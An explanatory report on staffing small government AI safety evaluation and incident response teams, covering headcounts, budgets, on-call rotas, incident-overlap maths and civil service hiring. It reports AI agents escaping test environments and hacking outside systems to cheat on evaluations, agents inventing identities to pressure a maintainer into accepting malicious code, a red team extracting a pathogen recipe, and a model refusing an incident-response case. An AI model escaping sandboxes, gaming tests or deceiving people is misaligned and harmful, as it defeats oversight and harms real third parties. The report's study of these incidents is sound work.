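# Staffing and Career Design for Small AI Safety Evaluation and Incident Response Teams

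## What the teams do, who employs them and how large they are

AI safety evaluation and incident response teams are small groups of specialists, mostly employed by governments, who test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and help deal with the damage when one causes harm. Britain announced the first in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It is now called the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. The United States set up a centre the same year, since renamed twice and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Japan's institute and the European Union's AI Office date from 2024, and Australia, Canada, France, India and Singapore have similar bodies.

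These teams range from a few dozen to about two hundred people. They compete for staff with the companies whose products they test, which can pay many times more. Their work comes in bursts because governments cannot control when a company releases a model or when a model breaks into somebody's computers. Managers therefore have to decide how many specialists to employ all year, how to attract and keep them, and where to find extra people at short notice.

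### Two jobs

Evaluation is structured testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. A New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express in May 2026, describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it produced a recipe. This is red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses first. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute passes what it finds to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

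Other evaluations measure what a model can do, leaving its safeguards aside. UK AISI staff found, for instance, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. Such tests are labour-intensive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding (the tools and instructions that surround it), so testers have to try many set-ups before they know what the model can do at its best. Someone then reads hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it reached the answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

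IFP expects most of the early technical work to go into building the tests, which can then run for many years before they need a major update. If so, a team could hire its engineers early and later move them to running tests. That is plausible for a bank of biology questions, but less so for tests of hacking by AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), because once an agent can escape the test environment, the environment needs rebuilding.

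The UK's AI minister told Parliament in a written answer (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) that the institute had tested over 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, which is a little more than one a month. Some evaluations are very quick. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and learning from an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) sets out what a response policy has to cover. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Responders first triage the event, deciding how serious it is and who has to act. They reproduce the behaviour to verify that it happened as reported. They choose whether to cut the system off at once or watch it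 a little longer to learn more. Throughout, they keep a chain of custody, a record of who has held the affected systems and data, and communicate with everyone who needs to know.

Brennen also warns that finding the cause of an incident can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, so that people know what to do with it in the meantime. The length of the investigation matters most for staffing, because an incident can take people off their other work for much of a month.

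Evaluation and incident response draw on overlapping skills. Machine learning engineers build and run the tests, and after an incident they can rerun the model under the same conditions. Cybersecurity specialists write the attack scenarios and can trace how an agent escaped. Biologists and chemists judge whether a recipe would work, which an engineer cannot tell by reading it. IFP expects American evaluators to share much of that work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already have the experts.

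Incident response adds two skills that a research institute rarely needs day to day. The first is digital forensics, the recovery and preservation of logs and other traces. The second is case management, where one person keeps the timeline, tracks who needs to answer whom, and talks to the developer, the victims and the ministers. A June 2026 job advert (the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*) lists UK AISI's functions as research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. The list does not include forensics or incident response, although the director is expected to support decisions in "time-critical and high-risk contexts".

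Even so, governments tend to turn to the evaluators when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, because reproducing an incident is in practice an evaluation, with the same scaffolding, long transcripts and need for access to the model. UK AISI gets that access through voluntary agreements with the developers, and few people outside the companies have similar access. Evaluators may also be the first to see an incident, because it happens in their own tests. The drawback is that a team of this size has nobody spare, so every week an engineer spends on reconstruction delays the evaluation of the next model.

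### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, AP reported. Four days later, UK AISI disclosed that in its own routine tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The scenario was fictional,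 but the institute acknowledged that the people and organisations affected were real, in a statement carried by The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). The institute had run the challenge 122 times, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, and somebody may have to review the record of each run. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had also hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training.

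For the public teams this meant several kinds of extra work at once. UK AISI had to establish what its own test had done, which made it both investigator and participant. Parliament also wanted answers. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, asked for the government's assessment of the Hugging Face incident and of the reporting rules for such events, and gave him two weeks to reply. The institute is the obvious source for that assessment. Three days later the chair of another committee complained to the institute's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay coincided with the incidents, though slow replies have many causes and nobody has tied this one to them.

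The extra work continued after the summer. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited the escaped agents when she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). At the end of November the British prime minister offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These open-ended commitments fall to the same hundred or so specialists, in addition to their testing.

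### Headcounts and budgets

UK AISI has approximately 200 staff, of whom over 100 are technical, according to its job advert. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees, from a month earlier, almost certainly counts only the technical staff. The institute is a directorate of the government's science department, so its staff are civil servants. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, out of £240 million that the government granted in 2025. In October the government promised another £120 million, though AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for spending it.

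CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department, and is much smaller than its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The story calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures and the lack of a permanent leader, but gives no headcount. IFP counts $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

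The funding does allow a rough guess at headcount. IFP estimates that one senior specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and $15 million for 43, with nothing left for computing. A team with more junior staff could be somewhat larger, but would be unlikely to exceed a few dozen, so individual moves matter. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which would be a tenth of the staff in a team of thirty.

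The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its staff total, like Britain's, can mislead. A Commission official put it at around 145 in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, but that includes lawyers, economists, policy staff and administrative assistants across six units. Only one unit, AI Safety, supervises the most capable models. Stan gives it 36 people; tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico, gives 37; and Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Counting on different days or counting different contracts could explain these small differences. AP also reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people as enforcement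 began, but that number is so close to the unit's existing size that these may well be the same people.

The EU AI Office has grown slowly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. By the following August, it had added at most 20 on net.

Japan's institute had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, when a draft government plan called for "immediately" doubling that number, or close to it, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). It is unclear whether that has happened, as the institute's July 2026 overview, Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), describes its structure but gives no headcount. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part. The secretariat sits inside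 IPA, a government-affiliated IT agency, and there are teams for strategy, evaluation and security. The institute has published one guide to red-teaming and another to AI incident response, so on paper it covers both evaluation and incident response.

| Team | Employer | Staff | Budget | Date of staff figure | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK science department | about 200, over 100 of them technical | about £66m a year, plus £120m promised in October 2026 | June 2026 | AI Security Institute; Mint; AFP |
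| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | no firm count; the budget suggests a few dozen | $10m a year | November 2026 | ABC News; IFP |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | about 145, some 36 of them in the AI Safety unit | not stated | July and August 2026 | Dagens PS; Stan |
| Japan's institute | IPA, a government-affiliated agency | about 30, with a plan to double | not stated | December 2025 | Asia News Network |

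Three estimates of how large such a team should be all come to about 150 people or more. IFP estimates that a centre able to carry out all of CAISSI's assigned tasks would cost $84 million a year, against $26 million for a minimal version. The four main lines of work in the larger plan total $52 million, which would fund about 150 people at IFP's own rate, before support staff. For the EU, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), and Dagens PS reports that the job will probably need more than 150.

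The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. IFP got its numbers by talking to people at evaluation organisations and comparing its results with staffing at peer institutions, including UK AISI, so UK AISI's size is not a fully independent check on them. IFP was also arguing for a bigger budget. Nobody in this debate has measured how the quality or speed of the work changes with the number of staff.

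### The vocabulary of staffing

A cadre is a small body of specialists managed as one group, with shared entry standards, grades and training. The headcounts above mostly describe standing staff, the people a team employs whether or not an incident is under way. A surge is a short period in which the work exceeds what the standing staff can do, as in August 2026. During a surge, a team can have its own people work longer and delay other tasks, or it can bring in outsiders.

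Secondment is a temporary move to another organisation, with a right or expectation of return to the home employer. Ad hoc secondment is arranged only after the need arises, with no prior agreement on who will move, their terms or their vetting. American agencies can already borrow staff from one another and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from outside the federal government. IFP lists both routes as stopgaps for CAISSI but thinks they would not be enough for even the minimal version of the centre.

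A reserve is a list of vetted people, or a contract with a firm, agreed in advance and called on during a surge. The EU has something similar, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before AI Act enforcement began (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). But the Commission describes the panel as advisory, and advising is a lighter commitment than dropping one's own work to join an investigation.

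A tour of duty is a fixed-term government job, usually of one to four years, that is not meant to become a career. Some UK AISI staff use the phrase for their own time there. A technical ladder is a line of promotion that raises specialists' pay and rank without requiring them to manage people. Security clearance, or vetting, is a government background check that people must pass before seeing classified material. This matters a good deal in a surge, when even highly skilled volunteers may lack clearance.

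### What kind of evidence exists

Direct evidence on how to staff these teams is thin. It consists mostly of job adverts, budget requests, press releases, letters from parliamentary committees, and news stories that rely on unnamed officials. These are useful for headcounts and dates, but much less useful for showing whether one arrangement works better than another. None of the sources on these four teams cites a controlled study, such as a comparison of teams that hold a reserve with similar teams that borrow staff when they need them, though one may still exist.

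Cybersecurity teams, public health agencies, nuclear inspectorates and accident investigators have kept small expert staffs for events they cannot schedule for longer than AI safety teams have, and researchers have measured some of the effects of shortages in those staffs. How far their experience applies to AI depends on the skill. A forensic analyst who has worked on ordinary network intrusions could probably help with a case like Hugging Face within days. Far fewer people know how to draw out an unreleased model's full capabilities, and most of them already work for the developers or for the teams that would be asking for help.

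## How many people round-the-clock cover and surges require

Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) have long had to work out how many people round-the-clock cover requires. Their calculations apply to AI safety teams almost unchanged, because they depend on working hours and holidays and hardly at all on the subject matter. Staffing for several incidents at once is harder to plan, because it depends on how often incidents happen and how long they last, and for AI the estimates of both are still guesses.

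### Filling one seat all week

If everyone worked 37.5 hours a week and never took a day off, keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week would take about four and a half people. *How many people does one 24/7 post need?* (2026), by the scheduling software company Soon, adjusts that figure for absence in 17 countries. For Britain, it starts with the 261 weekdays in a year and subtracts 28 days of statutory leave (including public holidays), 4.4 days of sickness and 3 days of training. That leaves 225.6 days, or 1,692 hours, which is about 32 hours a week. Filling the seat for a year takes 8,766 hours, or 5.18 people, so five people can nearly cover it and six can do so without overtime.

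The result varies by country. France needs 6.15 people, largely because of its 35-hour week, while the United States needs 4.47. The American figure includes no paid leave, since US law requires none. Federal employees do get leave, and subtracting 20 days a year raises the figure to about 4.9. The British figure is also low, because it allows three days of training, which is very little for people whose field changes every few months. Ten more days away from the desk would raise it to 5.4. Soon has a commercial interest in making rosters look difficult, but the inputs are simple enough that a manager can replace them with the team's own absence records, including parental leave and months when a post is vacant.

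A serious incident at night needs at least two people, one to preserve the logs while the other talks to the developer. *How to Set Up CSIRT and SOC* (2020), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, therefore puts two people on each eight-hour shift, which takes 12 extra staff. ENISA's older guide, *A step-by-step approach on how to set up a CSIRT*, also gives about 12, including cover for sickness and holidays. CMU/SEI (2003), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, estimates that a basic telephone hotline needs four to six people. Four people couldn't sustain this, since each would work 42 hours a week with no holidays, but six agrees with the calculation above. All these estimates come from roughly the same division, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that the numbers work well in practice.

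Twelve people is a lot for an AI safety team. At the Institute for Progress's rate for senior specialists, they would cost $4.2 million a year, or 42% of CAISSI's budget. They would be about 40% of the staff at Japan's institute, which has around thirty people. Most of them would also have little to do at night. ENISA's older guide advises new teams to check whether their users need night cover or only want it, since a warning sent at midnight doesn't help someone who won't read it until nine in the morning.

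A government AI team seems to have little need for a staffed night desk. The developer or the hacked company controls the affected systems and can switch them off. The government's evaluators contribute mostly over the following days, by reproducing the behaviour and working out its cause. The team still needs someone to take reports at night, judge how serious they are and wake the right people, but one person can do that by phone from home.

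### On-call rotas

People on call go home, but they keep a phone and laptop nearby and agree to start work within a set time. The best-known rules are Google's, based on the engineers who run services such as Search and Gmail. Google's *Being On-Call* says the limit is typically five minutes for services whose failure users notice at once and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A 30-minute limit still leaves time for a quick errand. An AI safety team could probably accept 30 minutes or longer, because there is little it can switch off itself.

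Google engineers may spend at most 25% of their working time on call. Google keeps two people on call at once, a primary and a secondary, usually for a week at a time. If each person serves one week in four, filling both roles takes eight people. A team split between two sites in different time zones needs six people at each site, but nobody has to work at night.

A rota can also be too large. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with live problems lose touch with the system and discover the gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if two people are on call at a time for week-long shifts, a rota of more than 26 people would leave somebody without a turn.

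Having eight people on call takes much less staff time than having twelve people on shifts. Under the 25% cap, on-call work takes at most the equivalent of two full-time jobs, which leaves the rest of the team's time for other work. The published minimums compare as follows.

| Arrangement | People needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incident handling and security bulletins only | at least 4 | ENISA |
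| Full service in office hours | at least 6 to 8 | ENISA |
| On-call rota at one site, two people on call | at least 8 | Google |
| On-call rota across two sites | at least 6 at each | Google |
| One seat filled at all hours, Britain | 5.18, so 6 | Soon |
| Two seats filled at all hours | about 12 | ENISA |

None of these minimums comes from a controlled comparison. Carnegie Mellon researchers found no standard size when they surveyed CSIRTs. In their survey, 31% of teams had one to five full-time staff and another 31% had six to ten. The researchers said they had forgotten to ask how many users each team served, which would have made the sizes much easier to interpret.

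Google's rule of eight has a drawback for small teams with varied work. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, many services don't generate enough work to occupy eight engineers, so one team often ended up covering several. Sometimes these services were so different that being on call for all of them was a heavy mental load. An AI safety team has a worse version of this problem, because a call at 2 a.m. could be about a pathogen recipe or an escaped agent, and few people can judge both.

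Teams usually manage round-the-clock cover by giving the person on call a smaller job. ENISA's *Good Practice Guide for Incident Management* divides the work among a duty officer who receives reports, a triage officer who decides whether the team should act, an incident handler who does the technical work and an incident manager who coordinates it. One junior person often does both the receiving and the triage, but ENISA advises against having only one or two people for all four roles. Many CSIRTs also have a small core team and an extended team of specialists, lawyers and press officers who join when needed. An AI safety team could do the same, with one generalist on call and a list of specialists to call. It might even let the national cybersecurity agency receive reports, where that agency already does so at all hours.

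Teams can also avoid night work by passing the duty between offices in different time zones. ENISA's older guide describes how the computer company Sun Microsystems did this with its incident desk, so that each office worked only in its own daytime. AI institutes in London, Washington and Tokyo are geographically well placed to do the same, but confidentiality makes it difficult. An incident report may describe weaknesses in an unreleased model, and ENISA notes that government teams' disclosure rules can prevent them from sharing incident details even with exchange staff from other CSIRTs.

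Google also says that nobody should handle more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because it found that an average incident takes six hours, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing the report. A typical shift should have none. Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that gets five incidents a shift. The engineers have time to patch each problem but not to find its cause, so the problems keep coming back, and some of the engineers leave for quieter teams.

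The six-hour figure doesn't apply to AI incidents, where finding the cause can take weeks. Four people working office hours for three weeks put in 450 hours, or 75 times as much. The person on call can therefore only contain an AI incident and hand it over in the morning. For an AI safety team, the number of crews ready to take over matters much more than the number of calls per shift.

New hires also need time before they can go on call, which most of Google's teams expect to take three to nine months. One new team of seven, four of them newly hired, took over as the primary team after three months, but it had spent a month shadowing the old team, which then stayed on as backup. A new government AI team has no old team to shadow. If its people stay for two years and need six months before they can go on call, a quarter of them aren't ready at any time. It must then employ eleven people to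 have eight on the rota.

### How often incidents overlap

Suppose, for illustration, that a team handles six incidents a year, each requiring four responders for three weeks. The total is 72 person-weeks, which fewer than two full-time people could cover if they could spread the work evenly over the year. But each incident needs four people at once, and two incidents can overlap.

To estimate how often incidents overlap, suppose they arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. The number open at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability that exactly *k* are open is *m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!, where *m* is the average number open, here 6 × 3/52 = 0.35. No incident is open 71% of the time, exactly one is open 24% of the time, and two or more are open about 5% of the time. These figures don't change much if some incidents last three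 days and others two months, as long as their lengths are independent and average three weeks.

| Incidents a year | Average number open | One or more open | Two or more open | Three or more open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 29% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 1.04 | 65% | 28% | 9% |
| 54 | 3.12 | 96% | 82% | 60% |

With six incidents a year, a single crew of four would fall short for only 5% of the year, or two and a half weeks, but it would often be busy when a new incident arrived. Incidents arrive at random and at least one is already open 29% of the time, so 29% of new incidents, or between one and two a year, would arrive while the crew was busy. At 18 incidents a year, a single crew would be at work about two-thirds of the time, and even two crews would fall short for four or five weeks a year.

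### Why small teams need more slack

In a Poisson distribution the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is the square root of the average. Planners in call centres and hospitals use this in a rule of thumb called square-root staffing. They provide enough capacity for the average load, *m*, plus a margin proportional to its square root, so capacity = *m* + *β*√*m*, where *β* is larger if being short-handed does more harm. The margin grows much more slowly than the load. With *β* set at 2, a team with an average of one incident open needs a margin of two extra crews, or 200% of its normal load. With four open the margin is four crews, or 100%, and with 25 open it is ten crews, or 40%.

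The rule is only approximate for small teams, so it is better to calculate the number of crews directly. Suppose the team in the example wants to be short of a crew less than 3% of the time. With six incidents a year, it needs two crews, or eight responders, who are busy with incidents 17% of the time. With 18 a year, it needs three crews, which are busy 35% of the time. With 54 a year, it needs seven crews, which are busy 45% of the time.

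Pooling responders across countries saves staff for the same reason. If three countries each have six incidents a year and two crews, they employ 24 responders in total, and each country is short of a crew about 0.5% of the time. A shared pool of four crews (16 people) covering all 18 incidents would give them slightly better protection with a third fewer staff, because all three countries rarely have incidents at once. The saving disappears if responders can't cross borders, or lack the vetting and model access to work on another country's case.

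A team can also have the same specialists respond to incidents and run evaluations when no incident is open, so that slack isn't wasted. This only works if some of the other work can wait. Google reserves at least half of its site reliability engineers' time for projects such as automation, which a manager can postpone. Evaluating a new model before its release is much harder to postpone, but building test environments and longer-term research can wait. Even a large team has no slack if everyone is scheduled on pre-release evaluations.

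Older guidance for CSIRTs makes a similar allowance. One handbook cited by the Carnegie Mellon researchers recommends that incident staff spend only 80% of their time on incidents, and another book recommends 55–65%, with the rest for training. Both figures are based on experience and mainly meant to prevent burnout, but they also leave spare hours for surges.

### Where the calculation breaks down

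The most serious fault in the example is that it assumes AI incidents arrive independently, which they probably don't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents came to light within about a month. They all happened because agents had become good enough at hacking to cause trouble outside their test environments. Once one company had found such a case, the others had good reason to check their own records. A flaw in software that several developers use could cause a similar cluster.

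Clustering makes the workload much more uneven. If the same 18 incidents a year arrive in six groups of three, the average number open is still 1.04, but three or more are open 29% of the time instead of 9%, and six or more are open 5% of the time instead of less than 0.1%. No incidents are open 71% of the time, up from 35%, so the team looks overstaffed for most of the year and is badly short-staffed when a cluster arrives. Pooling across countries helps much less with clusters, because the same model release reaches every country at once.

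Incidents with a shared cause don't each need a full investigation. Once a crew has established how an agent got out of one test environment, the next case may need only a check that the same thing happened. Clusters therefore take less work than the calculation suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

The example also treats responders as interchangeable, but a crew might consist of a machine learning engineer, a cybersecurity specialist, a forensic analyst and a case manager. A team with eight responders but only one forensic analyst can form only one full crew, so a second incident at the same time has to wait for the analyst. Holidays make this worse. On Soon's British figures, each person is at work on about 86% of weekdays. If only one person has each of the four skills, and absences are independent, all four people are at work on 56% of weekdays. With two people for each skill,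 all four skills are covered on 93% of weekdays. Hiring a second person for each skill is expensive, and the alternative is cross-training, where staff learn enough of a colleague's job to stand in.

Long incidents need relief shifts as well. The four responders in the example work normal office hours for three weeks, which is unrealistic while an agent is still loose or the press is calling. Filling all four roles for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, takes nine people on 37.5-hour weeks. Filling them day and night takes 18, which is more than half of a team the size of Japan's. In practice people work overtime for the first few days, but they can't do that for three weeks, so a manager has to decide early which roles can go unfilled at night.

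### What AI tools take over

ENISA's *Good Practice Guide* lists three options for a team facing more incidents: add incident handlers, do less for each incident, or automate. Automation is a much more serious option than when the guide was written, because AI agents can now search a hacked computer by themselves.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested 23 AI models as incident responders. The researchers ran realistic attacks on ten cloud servers, then gave each model copies of the disks and the alerts from a security product. The model had to find out what the attacker had done and write a plan to repair the damage. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had set off an alert, and the rest had left only changes in files and settings. Three AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints.

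The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning the repair. Conventional automatic scanning scored only 2.1% on finding the hidden mechanisms that let an attacker return after a clean-up, while the 23 models averaged 58.8%. But no model fully solved any of the ten cases, and every model was better at finding damage than at planning the repair. A typical plan stopped the malicious program but omitted changing the stolen passwords or checking that the customer's service still worked. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to work on one case, apparently for safety reasons, so its average covers only nine. A team relying on it for that case would have needed another responder.

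These scores are probably out of date already, because developers have released stronger models since. Scores also rose within the study, where the Claude Opus models went from 56.4% to 65.7% on planning over three releases. The checklist scores don't translate directly into staff numbers, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure how long a human team would have taken or how many people the models could replace. One of the three judges was Claude Opus 4.7, which may have favoured its own reports, although averaging over three judges limits the effect.

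AI tools could still save a lot of work early in an investigation. An agent could read the records of all 122 runs of UK AISI's hacking test overnight and list the suspicious ones. If such help shortened an average incident from three weeks to two, the team with 18 incidents a year would have a third less work, and its incidents would overlap much less often. It would have two or more open 15% of the time instead of 28%, and three or more 3% of the time instead of 9%. Faster reading won't help much if the team spends most of an incident waiting for a developer to hand over logs.

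AI safety teams also face a problem that ordinary CSIRTs don't: the best tool may come from the company under investigation. Using Anthropic's model to investigate an Anthropic incident would be awkward even if the model did the job well, and sending evidence to any developer's servers raises confidentiality concerns. A team can avoid both problems by running an open model on its own machines. The open model GLM-5.1 scored 76.3% and 59.2%, a little behind Claude Opus 4.7, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for independence, at least for the first pass.

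It is less clear that the tools will reduce the number of people a team needs. If a model finds four-fifths of the damage, somebody still has to look for the rest, and because nobody knows where it is, that means searching much of the disk again. The repair plan needs even more checking, since an unfinished repair lets the attacker back in. Experienced people also have to decide when the evidence is good enough, whether to cut a system off and what to tell ministers. If each incident needs one senior lead throughout and the team has only one, then at 18 incidents a year that person would be handling two or more at once 28% of the time, however many agents are working on the logs.

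AI tools are likely to move a small team's bottleneck from reading logs to senior judgement, and their first effect may be on whom the team hires. It would need fewer junior analysts and at least two or three people able to lead an investigation. But senior analysts start out as junior ones. ENISA gives duty and triage work to junior staff, and this work is among the easiest to hand to an agent. A team that automates it will need another way to teach newcomers what a real incident looks like.

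## Recruitment: routes, speed, pay and vetting

People who can lead an AI investigation usually have good jobs already and can find others quickly. AI companies normally take a recruit from application to first day in a week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring into the British civil service. Few of the departments it oversees could work that fast. UK AISI is the best-documented case of a government team trying to hire faster. It got permission to skip part of the usual process, but it still has to test candidates, make them an acceptable offer and wait for their security clearance.

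### What the law requires

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment*. The Commission sets Recruitment Principles based on this requirement and audits departments against them. According to the Commission's *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*, auditors check that the advert told candidates how the department would assess them, that the people sifting applications used the advertised criteria, and that records cover each candidate's application through to the outcome. A commissioner oversees competitions in person for senior posts at Pay Band 2 (usually directors) and above.

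These are reasonable rules for spending public money, but they take time and suit people who know the system. One commissioner advises applicants to write personal statements that refer explicitly to each essential criterion. Civil servants have probably had more practice at this than machine learning engineers who send the same CV to several companies.

In 2024–25, 74% of the people who won competitions chaired by a commissioner were already civil servants, up from 65% a year earlier (Civil Service World's *Civil service appointments down by 38%*). The process isn't necessarily biased, because insiders may apply in greater numbers or be better at running government departments. But UK AISI needed skills it couldn't find in government, so a process that mostly selects insiders was a poor fit.

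Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments on their own authority, and the Commission audits them afterwards.

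That freedom ends at Pay Band 2. The Commission must approve in advance any exception for a job at that level or for a lower-grade job whose salary reaches the band's minimum. The salary test affects AI teams because the pay needed to attract a software engineer can reach that minimum, even if the engineer manages nobody and ranks well below a director. Without some special arrangement, the department would then have to apply for approval as it would for a director.

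The Commission considered 442 requests for exceptions between January and November 2025, 176 of them for jobs at Pay Band 2 or above (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). Since August 2026 it has published monthly figures on how long it takes to decide requests (Civil Service Commission, 2026), so managers can allow for the wait when planning a hire.

### Class approvals

In 2024, UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued to the Commission that the team had to start work quickly and needed AI skills that the rest of government lacked. DSIT and the Commission then devised the class approval, in which the Commission agrees once to a type of job and a way of choosing people for it. The department can then appoint anyone who meets the conditions without applying separately for each person, and reports every appointment afterwards.

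| Route | What the Commission looks at | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and open competition, below Pay Band 2 | a sample of the department's campaigns | afterwards |
| Fair and open competition, Pay Band 2 and above | the whole competition, which a commissioner oversees | throughout |
| Exception on the department's own authority | a sample of cases | afterwards |
| Exception with prior approval | the individual case | before each appointment |
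| Bulk approval | a group of named people | once, before they start |
| Class approval | the type of job and the selection method | once, before the department has found anyone |

The pilot covered a small number of people. Its conditions included technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission monitored whether UK AISI met the conditions. The Commission then expanded the pilot, let DSIT make more exceptions, and offered the arrangement to other organisations.

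Class approvals remove an outside decision between choosing a candidate and making a firm offer, the period when a rival employer is most likely to hire that person. It is unclear how many days this saves, because the Civil Service Commission gives no hiring times from before or after the change. Its one-week figure is what candidates expect from industry, and the Commission doesn't claim that UK AISI matches it.

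The arrangement could also help in a surge, because the department gets permission before it knows whom it wants to hire. UK AISI could ask for a class approval covering forensic analysts and case managers, the two roles it is most likely to need suddenly. It would then not have to write a business case for the regulator in the week after an agent escapes.

### Fifteen appointments

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names and jobs of people whom departments appoint under class and bulk approvals at Pay Band 2 level. Its list for April to September 2025, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, has 33 entries, of which 15 are UK AISI appointments. All 15 are temporary, for 24 months. The other 18 are secondments, mostly of lawyers who joined the competition regulator from law firms for five to eight months.

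| Kind of job | Number | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 7 | Research Engineer (2), Software Engineer (2), Lead Research Engineer, Software Engineering Lead, Software Engineering Manager |
| Research and data | 4 | Head of Alignment, Research Lead, Senior Research Scientist, Societal Resilience Data Scientist |
| Testing | 1 | Head of Testing |
| Programmes, outside relations and security | 3 | Technical Programme Manager, Technical Engagement Lead, Chief Information Security Officer |

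Nearly half of those listed are engineers, which fits the view that building tests is the biggest early job for an evaluation team. No title mentions incidents or forensics. The list uses "Pay Band 2" for salary as well as grade. For the two software engineers it refers only to salary, and few organisations would call them senior managers.

The list also gives a rough idea of how much the institute depends on this route. If it kept making 15 such appointments every six months, each lasting two years, about 60 people would be on these terms at any time, or over half of its technical staff. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single half-year. It may be too high, because UK AISI reports its appointments in batches and six of the 15 are dated 24 October, after the period had officially ended. But the list also leaves out anyone paid less than the Pay Band 2 minimum and anyone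 whose name the department withheld, which pushes the estimate down. Because the appointments also end in batches, the institute may have to replace several people or extend their terms in the same month.

### Merit and openness

A department that doesn't have to hold an open competition can hire people it already knows without qualified outsiders ever hearing of the job. This is a particular concern in AI safety, where most specialists trained at a small number of companies, universities and charities, and many know one another.

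Appointments by exception were already under suspicion when the pilot began. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reports that a handful of appointments of people with links to the new Labour government led to accusations of cronyism in the summer of 2024. The Civil Service Commission launched two reviews and asked every department for details of the exceptions it had made since 1 July (Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches rapid review of appointments by exception*). DSIT had to explain its own numbers, and its *Response* said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff at UK AISI, with skills not currently available in the civil service.

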